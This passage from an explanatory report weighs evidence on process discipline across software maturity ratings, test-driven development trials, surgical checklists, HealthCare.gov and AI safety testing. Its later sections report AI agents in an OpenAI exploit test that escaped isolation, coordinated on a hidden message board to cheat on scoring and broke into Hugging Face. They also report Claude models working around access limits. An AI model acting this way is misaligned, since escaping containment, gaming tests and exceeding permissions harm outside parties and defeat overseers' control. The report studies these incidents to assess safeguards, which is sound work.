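Bach and Curtis agreed that some companies pursued ratings for their own sake. Bach called this "level envy", and Curtis recalled executives demanding "Level 5 by 1995!" Royce, who like Curtis supported the model, also complained in *CMM vs. CMMI* that firms had misused it. When a company improves its assessment answers more than its work, the link between rating and results weakens, so the true effect of discipline could be larger than comparisons of levels suggest.

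In 1991 Bollinger and McGowan criticised the military's use of the ratings as unfair and too narrow. Humphrey and Curtis (1991), in *Comments on 'A Critical Look'*, replied that the institute told evaluators not to base their contract recommendations on the grades. By 2009 Bollinger and McGowan had moved closer to the defenders, calling CMMI the "current best answer" to the question of which constraints are necessary, though not sufficient, for truly important software. The records are consistent with the claim that these constraints are not sufficient, but they don't establish that the constraints are necessary, because none of these studies shows that important systems fail without CMMI.

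### Where the benefit is clearest

In the severity study, the estimated severe share of development defects fell by about 25 percentage points between levels 1 and 5 on large projects but rose by 3 on small ones. Better tools and growing experience over time are a poor explanation for this difference, because they should help projects of both sizes. In Jørgensen's Norwegian survey, the choice of method similarly mattered mainly on projects above €1 million.

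Process discipline likely helps large projects more than small ones because several teams build parts that have to fit together, and reviews and strict version control can catch mistakes that no single team would notice. On a small project, a few people can keep track of the whole design without much formal procedure. Clear requirements matter because reviewers can check the work only against what the customer asked for.

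Together with the lower defect rates at Motorola and the firm with 30 products, this makes it likely that disciplined procedures reduce defects on large projects with clear requirements. The records do not show by how much, because none of the studies separates the effect of the procedures from other changes over time. The records also contain less evidence about other kinds of success. Herbsleb and colleagues included an index of Hughes Aircraft's costs against its budgets, and Diaz and Sligo reported, without figures, that costs and schedules tended to vary less from the plan at higher levels. The studies mainly compared defects, effort and speed, which do not show whether the finished systems gave customers the benefits they wanted.

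The evidence comes from firms that chose to improve, persisted for years and let researchers see their records. These firms evidently had executive support, and Curtis thought that improvement programmes often failed for lack of it. A firm that adopts the same procedures only because a customer or regulator requires them may gain less.

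## Trials and imposed rules

Companies usually improve their processes because their managers want to, so it is hard to separate the effect of the procedures from the effect of having such managers. This is easier when someone outside the team decides which procedure it follows, such as a researcher running an experiment or a government issuing a rule. Researchers have rarely assigned procedures to whole software projects. Most software experiments last a few hours, and the largest study of an imposed procedure described here comes from surgery.

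### Four companies build the same system

In 2003 the Simula Research Laboratory in Norway needed a web-based system to keep track of its software engineering studies. It sent one specification to 81 consultancies, received 35 bids and hired four companies to each build the full system (Anda, Sjøberg and Mockus, 2009, *Variability and Reproducibility in Software Engineering*). The companies worked in parallel and all used Java. Each supplied a project manager and two developers with about three years' experience.

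The researchers asked each company to follow the process in its bid rather than imposing one, and they chose the four companies to get a wide spread of prices. The study is therefore not a trial, but it removes several confounders because the requirements, client and team size were the same for all four.

Anda and colleagues judged each company's process mainly by how much effort it planned to spend on analysis and design before coding. They expected good results from B and D, which had the most money and took process seriously, fair results from A, which had less money but a strong emphasis on process, and poor results from C, which had little of either. The table compares these expectations with the actual results.

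| Company | Product quality expected | Reliability | Usability | Ease of maintenance | Delay expected | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | fair | good | good | good | fair | poor |
| B | good | good | fair | poor | good | fair |
| C | poor | poor | fair | poor | poor | poor |
| D | good | fair | good | good | good | good |

The researchers also graded delivery time and the hours the client had to spend on each project. Across all six measures, 11 of the 24 expectations were exactly right. Random guessing among three grades would get about eight right, so price and process together predicted the results only slightly better than chance.

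Company B, the main disappointment, produced an over-complicated system. It took its design method from a textbook, probably because it believed the client wanted to see one, and the researchers suspect that its developers applied the method too rigidly and lacked the skill for it. Company A's project manager was tempted to cancel halfway through to stop losing money, but the company finished the work to its usual standard to protect its reputation. The client got a better system than it had paid for, but the project finished 58 per cent late.

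Even the quality grades are open to question. Two experts rated company C's system hard to maintain, but in a later experiment on the same four systems it was the easiest to maintain, because it had so little code.

The spread between the companies is more useful than their ranking. Their systems were supposed to do the same thing, but the defects that users found, weighted by severity, ranged from 10 to 31 points, with a standard deviation of about half the average. With that much variation, a trial would need about 90 companies in each group, all building the same system, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a process that cut defects by 20 per cent. An estimate from four companies is rough, but the number of companies needed explains why nobody has run such a trial on whole projects.

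The bids varied even more, with a standard deviation of about two-thirds of the average price. In tenders for Norwegian road projects of similar cost, prices varied less than a third as much.

### Writing tests first

Experiments on a single practice are much cheaper to run, and researchers have often chosen test-driven development. The programmer writes a small automated test for a feature that does not exist yet, writes enough code to pass the test, tidies the code and starts again, ideally every five to ten minutes. This practice suits the study of process discipline because its steps are precise and software can record whether the programmer follows them.

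*A Family of Experiments on Test-Driven Development* (Santos, Vegas and colleagues, 2020) reports 12 experiments with 411 participants at four companies and eight universities. The experiments compared test-driven development with a "test-last" method, in which programmers take the same small steps but write each test after the code. Participants worked alone for two and a half hours on each exercise, such as writing a program to keep score in a bowling game or to steer a vehicle around obstacles on a grid. The researchers ran about 50 hidden tests on each of these programs and recorded the percentage that passed.

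Programmers who wrote tests first scored about 7 points lower, out of 100, than those who wrote them last. The 95 per cent confidence interval ran from 14.5 points lower to 0.3 points higher, so the difference was not quite statistically significant. Results varied widely between sites. At one university the average was 65 with test-last and 36 with test-first, while at a company with only eight participants it was 50 with test-last and 68 with test-first.

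Earlier studies had been much more favourable. Santos and colleagues list 36 of them, with results from 39 per cent worse to 267 per cent better. Most were case studies rather than controlled experiments, and the case studies gave the most optimistic results. Most of the 36 also compared test-driven development with writing the whole system before testing any of it, which changes both the order of the work and the size of the steps. The case studies also usually lasted longer, so the participants had more time to learn the method. But a team that keeps using a method for years has probably found that it suits them, and a short experiment cannot reproduce that.

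All participants in the 12 experiments were beginners at test-driven development. The companies took part because the experiments came with a training course, which developers who already knew the method had little reason to attend. The results show what happens when programmers start using the method, not what experts achieve with it.

### Small steps or tests first

Fucci, Erdogmus and colleagues (2016), in *A Dissection of the Test-Driven Development Process*, asked which part of the method matters. They ran five-day workshops for 39 professionals at a security company and a gaming company. A tool in the programmers' editing software recorded every cycle of work and measured the typical length of a cycle, how steady the cycles were, the share in which the test came first and the share spent tidying code. The researchers checked which of these measures were associated with better programs,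 using 82 records, each of one person working on one task.

Test order dropped out of the analysis. Quality was higher when cycles were short and steady, although the evidence for steadiness was weaker (p = 0.09). Each extra minute in the typical cycle was associated with a drop in quality of about a third of a point, so quality was about 14 points higher with the average cycle of 8 minutes than with the longest in the data, 50 minutes. Cycles shorter than the recommended five to ten minutes were associated with little further improvement.

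Although the workshops were part of an experiment, this analysis was observational, because nobody assigned the programmers a cycle length. Better programmers may already work in short, steady steps, and if so, teaching those steps to others would achieve less. Together, the measures of how programmers organised their work explained only 12 per cent of the variance in quality, even in a classroom exercise.

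The recordings also show that the professionals only loosely followed the method they had just learned. About three-quarters of the sessions called for test-driven development, but on average only a third of the cycles began with a test. Another quarter were tidying, which the method also requires. Even if none of these cycles came from the test-last sessions, at least a fifth of the cycles in the test-driven sessions must have broken the procedure.

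Weak compliance makes a method look less effective than it is. If writing tests first adds 10 points when programmers always do it, but the test-first group does it only half the time and the other group never does, an experiment will show a gain of about 5 points. Weak compliance doesn't reverse an effect, though, and test-first programmers in the 12 experiments did slightly worse. Even if they wrote tests first only half the time, the most favourable figure in the confidence interval, a gain of 0.3 points, would imply a full benefit of only 0.6 points. Poor compliance is therefore unlikely to be hiding a large benefit for beginners.

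*Comparing the Results of Replications in Software Engineering* (2020) reports the opposite result at F-Secure, a cybersecurity company, where test-driven development beat test-last at all three sites by varying amounts. Three of the four workshops that Fucci and colleagues analysed also took place at separate sites of a large Finnish security company, so these are probably the same sessions. In those workshops, everyone used test-last for the vehicle exercise and test-driven development for the bowling exercise. Santos and colleagues found that programmers generally score higher on bowling. At one of their universities, the averages were 50 for bowling and 11 for the vehicle exercise. If the sessions are the same, the easier exercise could explain the advantage of test-driven development at F-Secure.

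Industrial experiments are scarce. *Does the performance of TDD hold across software companies and premises?* (2018) found only two earlier industrial experiments that measured whether the programs worked, and neither could isolate the effect of test-driven development.

### Training in a disciplined method

A five-day workshop may be too short for the benefits of discipline to appear. *A Longitudinal Cohort Study on the Retainment of Test-Driven Development* (Fucci, Romano and colleagues, 2018) followed 30 volunteer students in Italy for about five months. The students programmed in their own way, then learned test-driven development and used it, and five months later programmed both ways again. The method had no significant effect on quality or on how much working software the students produced. They did write more tests when they used it, both just after the training and five months later.

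The researchers concluded that companies should adopt the method, because more tests help people who later look for faults. That is reasonable, but the study did not measure whether the tests helped in this way. The number of tests shows that the students followed the procedure, but it does not show that their software was better.

Humphrey, whose ideas lie behind the maturity levels, also designed the Personal Software Process, a method for individual programmers. They start by recording their time and mistakes, then learn to estimate new work from these records. Later they learn to review their designs and code against a personal checklist before testing.

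In *The Personal Software Process* (Abrahamsson and Kautz, 2002), 17 students at Copenhagen Business School wrote eight programs while learning the method. The median number of defects fell from 67 per thousand lines in the first three programs to 48 in the last three, and defects found in testing fell from 10 to 5. The students' estimates of how long a program would take improved, but their estimates of its size did not.

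The study had no control group, and the students were also learning to program. One wrote in the course feedback, "I finally got the hang of pointers in C++." Anyone who writes eight programs in a term will probably make fewer mistakes by the end, with or without a method. The programs also grew, from about 90 lines in the first to 455 in the last. The students counted their own defects. Other researchers had found that data from these courses often contain errors, so Abrahamsson and Kautz checked every assignment and queried inconsistencies. The results exclude the five students who enrolled but did not pass.

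The finding on reviews is more convincing. In the last three programs, the students spent about 10 per cent of their time on reviews, which caught 27 per cent of all defects before testing began. This result does not depend on a comparison with their earlier work, and it agrees with Bull HN's experience that inspections find defects with less effort than testing does. Abrahamsson and Kautz endorse Prechelt and Unger's warning that the method's benefits often do not appear during the course and do not follow automatically afterwards.

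### How far the software experiments reach

The most serious limitation of these experiments is that the tasks are small. The bowling and vehicle programs are a few hundred lines of code written by one person. In company records and in Jørgensen's survey, disciplined or agile methods showed advantages mainly on larger projects, so these experiments test discipline where it is likely to matter least. A null result on a two-hour exercise is evidence against the claim that the method always helps, but it is little evidence about the method's effect on a system that a team maintains for ten years.

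The use of students probably matters less, because replacing them with professionals would not have produced a more favourable result. Of the 411 participants in the 12 experiments, 352 were students, but test-driven development lowered the professionals' scores more than the students'. Santos and colleagues suggest that professionals may resist a new method more, or that their scores may have had further to fall because they did better with test-last development.

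Recent randomised trials show that experiments in realistic conditions are possible. *How much does AI impact development speed?* (2024) recruited full-time engineers at Google, and *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025) randomised real tasks in large open-source projects. Both tested AI coding tools rather than procedures (*How rising AI capability distorts comparisons* covers the second). A company could use the same design to randomly choose which code changes get a second reviewer. This design would not work for planning or stage reviews, which apply to a whole project.

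### A checklist in eight hospitals

Surgical teams also do complicated work under time pressure, and hospitals record whether patients die. In 2008 the World Health Organization tested a 19-item checklist in eight hospitals, from Seattle to Ifakara in Tanzania. At three points in each operation, staff confirm basic details aloud, such as the patient's identity, the surgical site and whether the patient has received antibiotics. *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) compared patients treated before and after the hospitals introduced the checklist. The table compares its results with those of a later study in Ontario.

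| | Pilot, before | Pilot, after | Ontario, before | Ontario, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospitals | 8 | 8 | 101 | 101 |
| Operations | 3,733 | 3,955 | 109,341 | 106,370 |
| Deaths (%) | 1.5 | 0.8 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| Complications (%) | 11.0 | 7.0 | 3.86 | 3.82 |

Deaths in the pilot fell from about 56 to about 32. The fall was large and statistically significant, and it did not depend on any single hospital. In the four hospitals in high-income countries, the fall in deaths from 0.9 to 0.6 per cent could be due to chance, but complications fell clearly, from 10.3 to 7.1 per cent.

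An effect of this size would easily justify using the checklist, but the checklist is far from determining a patient's outcome. Whether a patient had surgery before or after it was introduced explains only about 0.5 per cent of the variance in complications. Most patients had no complications even before the checklist, and some still had them afterwards.

The pilot had no control group, so anything else that changed at the hospitals in those months could have contributed to the results. The hospitals also received much more than the checklist. Haynes and colleagues required a local investigator to lead the project and the hospital's management to support it. They told each investigator where the hospital's practice was weak, supplied a training video and visited every site. Each hospital had a full-time data collector, who watched more than a third of the operations.

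Haynes and colleagues also checked whether staff had carried out six safety measures, such as counting the sponges and giving antibiotics in time. They did all six in 34.2 per cent of operations before the checklist was introduced and 56.7 per cent afterwards. Even with this much support, staff omitted at least one measure in more than four operations in ten.

Those six measures alone can hardly explain the results. The share of patients who received all of them rose by 22.5 percentage points. If these additional patients had faced the average risk, and the measures had prevented all their complications, the overall complication rate would have fallen by about 2.5 points instead of 4. Some other patients probably received more of the measures than before without receiving all six. The checklist also made surgeons, anaesthetists and nurses introduce themselves and discuss the operation, which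 may have helped in ways the researchers could not measure. Staff may also have taken more care because they were part of a study. The results were much the same with and without an observer in the room, but staff knew about the study either way.

### The checklist across Ontario

From July 2010, Ontario's health ministry required hospitals to report publicly how often they used a surgical checklist. The ministry did not require them to use one, but every hospital studied in *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) had introduced a checklist by that September. The study compared operations in the three months before each hospital introduced its checklist with operations in the three months after.

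Neither deaths nor overall complications fell significantly. Of the 17 complications examined, only unplanned returns to the operating theatre became significantly rarer, falling from 1.94 to 1.78 per cent. Deep vein blood clots and long spells on a ventilator became slightly more common. No hospital had a significant change in deaths.

Urbach and colleagues' finding of no significant reduction is compatible with a small one. After adjustment for differences between patients, the odds of death were 9 per cent lower with the checklist, with a confidence interval from 20 per cent lower to 3 per cent higher. A true fall from 0.71 to 0.65 per cent would save about 60 lives in every 100,000 operations. Detecting it reliably would take about 290,000 operations in each period, nearly three times as many as they had. But their data rule out anything close to the halving of deaths in the pilot.

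Ontario's patients were at lower risk, since 61 per cent of the operations did not involve a hospital stay, but this does not explain the difference. Among patients who did stay, deaths fell from 1.71 to 1.58 per cent. This was about the same proportional fall as among all patients, and it was also not statistically significant.

Critics thought that many Ontario hospitals had not really used the checklist. Almost all the large community hospitals reported using it in 99 or 100 per cent of operations. The title of The Hospitalist's *Self-reported ‘100%’ compliance unlikely* sums up the main objection in the editorial that Lucian Leape, of the Harvard School of Public Health, wrote to accompany the study. The hospitals supplied the figures themselves, knowing that the ministry would publish them. Often a nurse recorded whether the team had completed the form. The figures date from 2013, well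 after the operations in the study. The measured rate of 56.7 per cent in the pilot makes near-perfect use in Ontario hard to believe, although the pilot measured whether staff had carried out the safety steps, while Ontario's hospitals reported only whether they had used the checklist.

Poor compliance could explain the whole gap only if it were very widespread. If introducing the checklist as the pilot hospitals did cuts deaths by 47 per cent, a 9 per cent fall implies that about one operation in five got the full benefit, assuming the others got none. Even a 20 per cent fall, the most favourable end of the confidence interval, implies only about two in five. Either most of the reported compliance was empty or the pilot overstated the checklist's effect, and both are probably partly true.

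The checklist may also have added little because hospitals were already following many of its steps. All four high-income hospitals in the pilot routinely gave antibiotics and monitored patients' oxygen levels before they adopted it.

Other studies point to modest and uneven gains. *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved*, a review of 25 studies, includes a US study in which wound infections after bowel surgery fell from 24.1 to 11.5 per cent, but infections overall hardly changed. Because that study looked at seven kinds of surgery, there would be about a 30 per cent chance of at least one "significant" result even if the checklist had no effect. *The Role of WHO Surgical Checklists in Reducing Postoperative Adverse Outcomes* covers 13 studies published between 2009 and 2021. None was a randomised trial, and all used convenience samples.

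*Surgical checklists*, an article on the human side of the procedure, describes the evidence for the checklist as overwhelmingly positive but notes that its use sometimes falls short. Gama, Backman and Oliveira (2022), in *Impact of surgical checklist and its completion on complications and mortality*, examined checklist completion in urgent bowel operations at an Ottawa hospital and the reasons staff sometimes left it incomplete. Comparing patients with and without a completed checklist can mislead, however, because staff are most likely to skip it when a patient is close to death. Skipped checklists would therefore be associated with bad outcomes even if the checklist did nothing.

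### Willing and unwilling users

Studies of people who chose a procedure usually report bigger gains than studies of people who had to use it. The surgical checklist pilot needed enthusiastic local leaders, while Ontario's policy covered everyone. Urbach and colleagues note that the only other studies with effects close to the pilot's combined the checklist with team training or a wider safety programme. But 97 of the 101 Ontario hospitals also ran a special programme or training when they introduced the checklist. Training was evidently not enough, though the study does not show how good it was.

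Direct tests do not support commitment as an explanation for the gap. Urbach and colleagues reasoned that hospitals that adopted the checklist early were probably keener on it, but found that those hospitals did no better than later adopters. In the experiments on test-driven development, participation was voluntary everywhere except at two universities. Test-first programmers scored about 2 points higher than test-last programmers at one of these universities and 11 points lower at the other, and both results are within the range of the other experiments. Both tests are crude, since early adoption is a poor measure of enthusiasm and a student who volunteers for a course bonus may not care about the method. The other explanation is selection. Sites that expect a procedure to work are more likely to join a pilot, and researchers are more likely to publish successful pilots.

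There is firmer evidence that adopting a procedure differs from using it, because some studies measured both. Professionals in the five-day workshops wrote tests first in a minority of cycles, and pilot hospitals with full-time observers still missed safety steps for 43 per cent of patients. A maturity rating or a hospital's own report can therefore describe the paperwork accurately but misrepresent what people did. Public reporting can widen this gap because it rewards completed forms whether or not anyone did what they describe.

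The pilot is relevant to a manager who intends to train the team, watch what it does and correct it, while Ontario's experience is relevant to a government that can require a procedure but cannot directly supervise its use. For the government, half-hearted compliance is part of the rule's effect, not a measurement error.

Tighter supervision, the natural response to poor compliance, may do harm. Rasul and Rogger (2018) studied about 4,700 public projects in Nigeria, where civil servants mostly did not choose the management practices they work under. Organisations that gave their staff more autonomy completed more of their projects, and those that monitored staff more closely completed fewer. Joslin and Müller's survey of project governance had broadly similar results.

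The Nigerian result is a correlation, and the causation could run the other way, since managers have more reason to watch staff closely when projects are already failing. It also covers only whether projects were finished, not whether anyone used them. Monitoring is also different from process discipline, because staff with a lot of autonomy may follow good procedures on their own. Still, if discipline determined outcomes and close supervision produced discipline, the organisations that monitored most should have finished more projects, not fewer.

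## Inquiries into single failures

When a public project fails badly, governments usually order an inquiry. Investigators interview the people involved, read their documents and work back from the failure to earlier decisions. They often find a procedure the team skipped or never had, and recommend stricter procedures. Investigators can explain how a lapse led to one failure, but they can't tell from that case how often similar lapses lead to failure.

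### HealthCare.gov

The Affordable Care Act of March 2010 set a deadline of 1 January 2014 for new health insurance marketplaces, where Americans could compare and choose private plans. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the responsible federal agency, built HealthCare.gov for the 36 states that relied on it. The site opened on 1 October 2013, but technical faults kept most visitors from enrolling. According to The Washington Times (2014), a "desperate rescue effort" had succeeded by December.

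GAO's *Healthcare.gov* (2014) mainly reports problems with planning and oversight. To save time, CMS hired contractors before it knew how many states or people the site would serve. It agreed to cover the main contractor's costs whether or not the contractor finished the system, and it used an incremental development method that was new to the agency. Requirements kept changing, and the money CMS had committed to the main system rose from $56 million in September 2011 to more than $209 million in February 2014.

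CMS also moved the system's readiness review from March to September 2013, only weeks before the launch, and went ahead without the required approvals. It therefore opened the site without checking that it met its performance requirements. CMS withheld only about $267,000 from the contractor, or 2 per cent of the $12.5 million it paid in fees, according to later GAO testimony.

The inspector general of the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), the parent department of CMS, published a longer study, *HealthCare.gov* (2016). Investigators interviewed 86 officials, staff and contractors and read thousands of documents. They put most of the blame on a lack of clear leadership, which slowed decisions and kept CMS from seeing how much trouble the project was in. The inspector general's separate audit, *CMS Did Not Always Manage and Oversee Contractor Performance*, covered 20 of the 62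 contracts for the marketplace. CMS had rules for supervising contractors but did not always follow them. Healthcare Dive, a trade news site, reported that CMS sometimes missed contractors' delays as a result.

The postponed review plausibly contributed to the bad launch. A review in March would have left about six months to fix what it found, while one in September left almost no time. But the legal deadline may have caused both the postponement and the bad launch. An agency that could not delay the launch had a reason to put off reviews, and it also had too little time to build a kind of system that nobody had built before. The postponement would then be partly a result of schedule pressure, like the review cuts that Paulk and colleagues saw in immature organisations once a project fell behind.

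The repair of HealthCare.gov complicates the lesson further. In October 2013 the White House brought in a small group of engineers, some from companies such as Google. *Code Red*, Steven Brill's 2014 article in Time, describes how they set up a dashboard to measure the site's performance, held daily stand-up meetings and worked on the most urgent faults first. One of their rules was that the people who knew most about a problem should do the talking, whatever their rank. The inspector general's study credited the recovery to a "badgeless" culture, in which civil servants and contractors worked as one team, and to "ruthless prioritization".

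The engineers who rescued the system combined strict routines with little paperwork, as good agile teams do, although the rescue is sometimes described as a victory of talent over bureaucracy. Their task was also easier in some ways, because the system already existed, its faults were visible and the president wanted it fixed.

Costs kept rising despite closer scrutiny after the scandal. In January 2014 CMS gave another firm a $91 million contract to continue the work. By June the cost had passed $175 million, and key functions were still missing. The GAO attributed the increase to new requirements and other enhancements.

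Several states built their own marketplaces under the same law and to the same deadline. Kentucky's worked well from its first weeks, while Oregon gave up on its site in 2014. Investigators could have compared the two by checking whether Kentucky had held its readiness reviews on time and Oregon had not, but the GAO and the inspector general were examining the federal site.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

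In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit software flaws. The test, ExploitGym, ran in an isolated environment with some of the usual safeguards switched off to measure the models' full abilities. AI agents reached the internet through previously unknown flaws in a shared internal service. They then used login credentials exposed online, along with further flaws, to break into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data.

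OpenAI's own account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), and the accompanying technical report show that staff had several chances to act earlier.

| Date (2026) | What happened | How OpenAI responded |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission | Leaders handling the July outage did not know about the board |
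| 27 June | A monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity, which staff traced to ExploitGym and the message board | On-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
| 4–7 July | Agents overloaded the shared service, and staff found that someone had taken control of it | Staff rebuilt the service, closed the known gaps and restarted the tests |
| 8–13 July | Agents set up a new message board and broke into Hugging Face | None at the time |
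| 19–21 July | A monitoring tool flagged new activity inside OpenAI | Staff stopped the test, linked it to the break-in and told the public |

Hugging Face announced a security incident on 16 July. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked the company whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

The independent inquiry barely covers these decisions. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days at OpenAI for *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 had joined the attack. Most were trying to learn how the test was scored so that they could cheat without detection. But the agreed scope excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards,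 its own investigation and its planned repairs.

OpenAI also had the right to remove non-public information from the report, although the investigators stated that they had disclosed any removal important to their conclusions. They had too much material to read themselves, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, to analyse it. They warned that it often adopted the viewpoint of the agents it was reviewing. The main evidence on process discipline therefore comes from the company under scrutiny and the state suing it.

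California's attorney general sued OpenAI on 16 November. The attorney general's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the Hugging Face attack "entirely foreseeable", alleging that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It also alleges that the company "ignored or missed" signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped. The state wants a court to order changes and make OpenAI give up any profits from the practices at issue. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the lawsuit singles out one company for a problem that every major AI lab has found (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

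Similar incidents at laboratories with different procedures would weaken the argument that OpenAI's particular lapses caused this one. They would not clear OpenAI, since the laboratories may share some weak procedures.

### What people could have known at the time

Hindsight bias is the tendency to think, once you know how something ended, that you could have predicted it. Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated it in 1975 by giving people descriptions of historical events, some of which included an outcome. People who had read an outcome thought it had been more likely than people who hadn't, and they differed about which facts in the description mattered. They were largely unaware that knowing the outcome had influenced them.

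Professional reviewers can also be swayed by how a case turned out. In 1991 Caplan, Posner and Cheney asked 112 anaesthetists to judge the care in 21 cases where a patient had come to harm. Some read a version in which the injury was temporary, and others read an otherwise identical version in which it was permanent. The share of ratings that called the care appropriate was 31 percentage points lower when the injury was permanent.

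How bad the decision of 27 June was at the time depends on how many similar alerts the staff received, even though it now looks like an obvious mistake. If they handled 200 a year and one came before a serious incident, the risk per alert would have been 0.5 per cent. Stopping the test might still have been right, because a pause does little harm compared with a break-in at another company, but an inquiry that looks only at the one alert cannot establish whether it was.

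California has evidence beyond hindsight, because people at OpenAI knew about the late-May observation, the June alert and the July outage before the attack. These events made it foreseeable that agents would misuse the shared service again. It is less clear that staff could have foreseen an attack on another company. OpenAI's technical report shows agents had already used exposed Hugging Face credentials in May, but not whether anyone at OpenAI noticed at the time.

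Hindsight also affects OpenAI's own claims. The company monitors the written reasoning of many of its models for signs of misbehaviour, but those monitors did not run on this test. OpenAI states that its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. But it had since improved its monitoring, partly by using what it learned from this incident, so finding the same behaviour again is an easy test. Its summary doesn't give the number of false alarms the system would have raised. An earlier alert also helps only if someone acts on it, and the staff on duty in June had advised that no action was needed.

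After the incident, OpenAI also tested how readily a model would compromise systems during ExploitGym tasks. It found that this tendency could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and controls that ChatGPT customers get. Because the tasks were the same and only the safeguards differed, this is much stronger evidence than the account of the failure. However, "could fall" suggests a best case, and the technical report describes the experiments as preliminary.

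### The missing cell

In the invented table of 200 projects in *What the claim says and what would count as evidence for it*, an inquiry would examine one of the 60 projects that lacked the process and failed, but none of the 40 that lacked it and succeeded. Investigators choose a case because it failed, which is selection on the outcome, and then search it for lapses. They will usually find some, because few projects follow every rule.

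Inquiries into failures leave out how many successful projects skipped the same procedure, and that number can completely change the conclusion. Suppose 100 of 1,000 projects fail, and inquiries find a skipped procedure in 95 of them. The table shows two possible cases, which differ only in how many of the 900 successful projects also skipped it.

| | Skipping is common | Skipping is rare |
|---|---|---|
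| Failures that skipped the procedure | 95 of 100 | 95 of 100 |
| Successes that skipped the procedure | 810 of 900 | 180 of 900 |
| Failure rate after skipping it (%) | 10 | 35 |
| Failure rate after following it (%) | 5 | 0.7 |
| Variance in outcomes explained (%) | 0.3 | 25 |

The inquiries would read the same in both scenarios, although skipping the procedure raises the risk of failure about fiftyfold where skipping is rare and only doubles it where skipping is common. Managers should treat a skipped procedure as an emergency in the first scenario, but in the second it explains almost nothing about which projects fail. Even where skipping is rare, nearly two-thirds of the projects that skip the procedure succeed, so process discipline would not determine outcomes there either.

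AI companies hold some of the missing evidence. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published in October, describes cases in which its Claude models exploited a basic software flaw, submitted a sensitive form on a real website and worked around limits on access to data, in some cases on US government sites. These cases had little effect in the real world. IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) reported that one model sent a police department a tip about a homicide. According to Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026), Anthropic afterwards cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.

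Anthropic presents these cases as examples, so nobody can calculate a rate from them. It judged them much less severe than incidents it had reported in July and September. In the July incidents, its models gained unauthorised access to real systems after a misunderstanding with a testing partner left a test environment connected to the internet. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reported that the company had reviewed more than 141,000 records from its cybersecurity testing, which gives a denominator that inquiries rarely have.

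Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* also reports that the company's monitors found test environments with faulty settings, which models had exploited without compromising any outside system. Inquiries that start from a failure miss such cases. If Anthropic counted them, along with the tests that had correct settings, it could estimate how much a faulty setting raises the risk of an outside compromise. METR wants AI companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

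The Hugging Face records allow one comparison of this kind. Of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model before the incident. These made up 22 per cent of all tasks but 93 per cent of the tasks agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as one that had been solved. Together with the agents' written reasoning, this is strong evidence that impossible tasks drove agents to cheat. A procedure for checking that tasks can be solved is therefore worth having.

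A comparison between the two models is less useful because Wijk and colleagues do not report how many agents ran on each, only that OpenAI launched tens of thousands across several models. An internal research model accounted for about 95 per cent of the agents in the attack and GPT-5.6 Sol for about 5 per cent, under the same weak safeguards. If OpenAI had launched equal numbers of each, the research model would have been about 19 times as likely to take part, and its training would matter as much as any missing control. If most of the agents ran on the research model, the difference would be much smaller.

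### What an inquiry can establish

Inquiries are good at establishing the order of events, which helps rule out reverse causation. A survey might record only that a failed project had no readiness review, whereas the GAO's dates show that CMS postponed the review before the launch failed. The failed launch therefore cannot have caused the postponement, although something earlier, such as the legal deadline, could have caused both.

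Investigators can also trace a mechanism step by step. OpenAI's records show agents finding the message board, passing credentials to one another and using them against Hugging Face. This is good evidence that the board contributed to the attack, even without a second incident for comparison. Investigators can learn more from an accident when they can compare it with an undisturbed case, as with the penalty that Google accidentally applied in training (*What good evidence on AI safety processes would require*).

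Investigators read internal documents, so they can also see whether people followed their own procedures. CMS departed from its schedule of reviews and its rules for supervising contractors. OpenAI had monitors but did not apply them to this test, and its incident response plan lacked clear rules on when to report misbehaving agents to senior staff.

CMS could have remedied its lapses by following its existing rules, but OpenAI had to extend its monitoring to new kinds of work and decide who could stop a test. Stricter compliance would not have been enough at OpenAI, because the company had tested and validated the isolated environment beforehand. The agents escaped by combining flaws that nobody at the company knew about, so repeating the same checks more carefully might well have produced the same approval. OpenAI now plans several independent barriers so that one unknown flaw does not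 let agents escape.

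## What is known about whether AI safety processes work

AI developers publish far more about their safety procedures than about whether those procedures prevent harm. Outside groups grade the procedures, and in a few documented cases a procedure has delayed a model. Researchers have rarely assigned a safety procedure at random and measured the result.

### The procedures developers use

The most prominent AI safety process is the written framework, in which a company lists dangerous abilities that its models might acquire, sets a threshold for each and states which safeguards it will add once a model crosses it. Anthropic published its first framework in September 2023, and OpenAI followed that December. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, such policies also usually cover when the company will test its models, who oversees the policy and how the company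 can change it.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three areas of ability, one of them biology and chemistry. Under OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a model reaches the top level for cybersecurity, "Critical", if it can either find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems and build working attacks on them without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such systems given only a goal.

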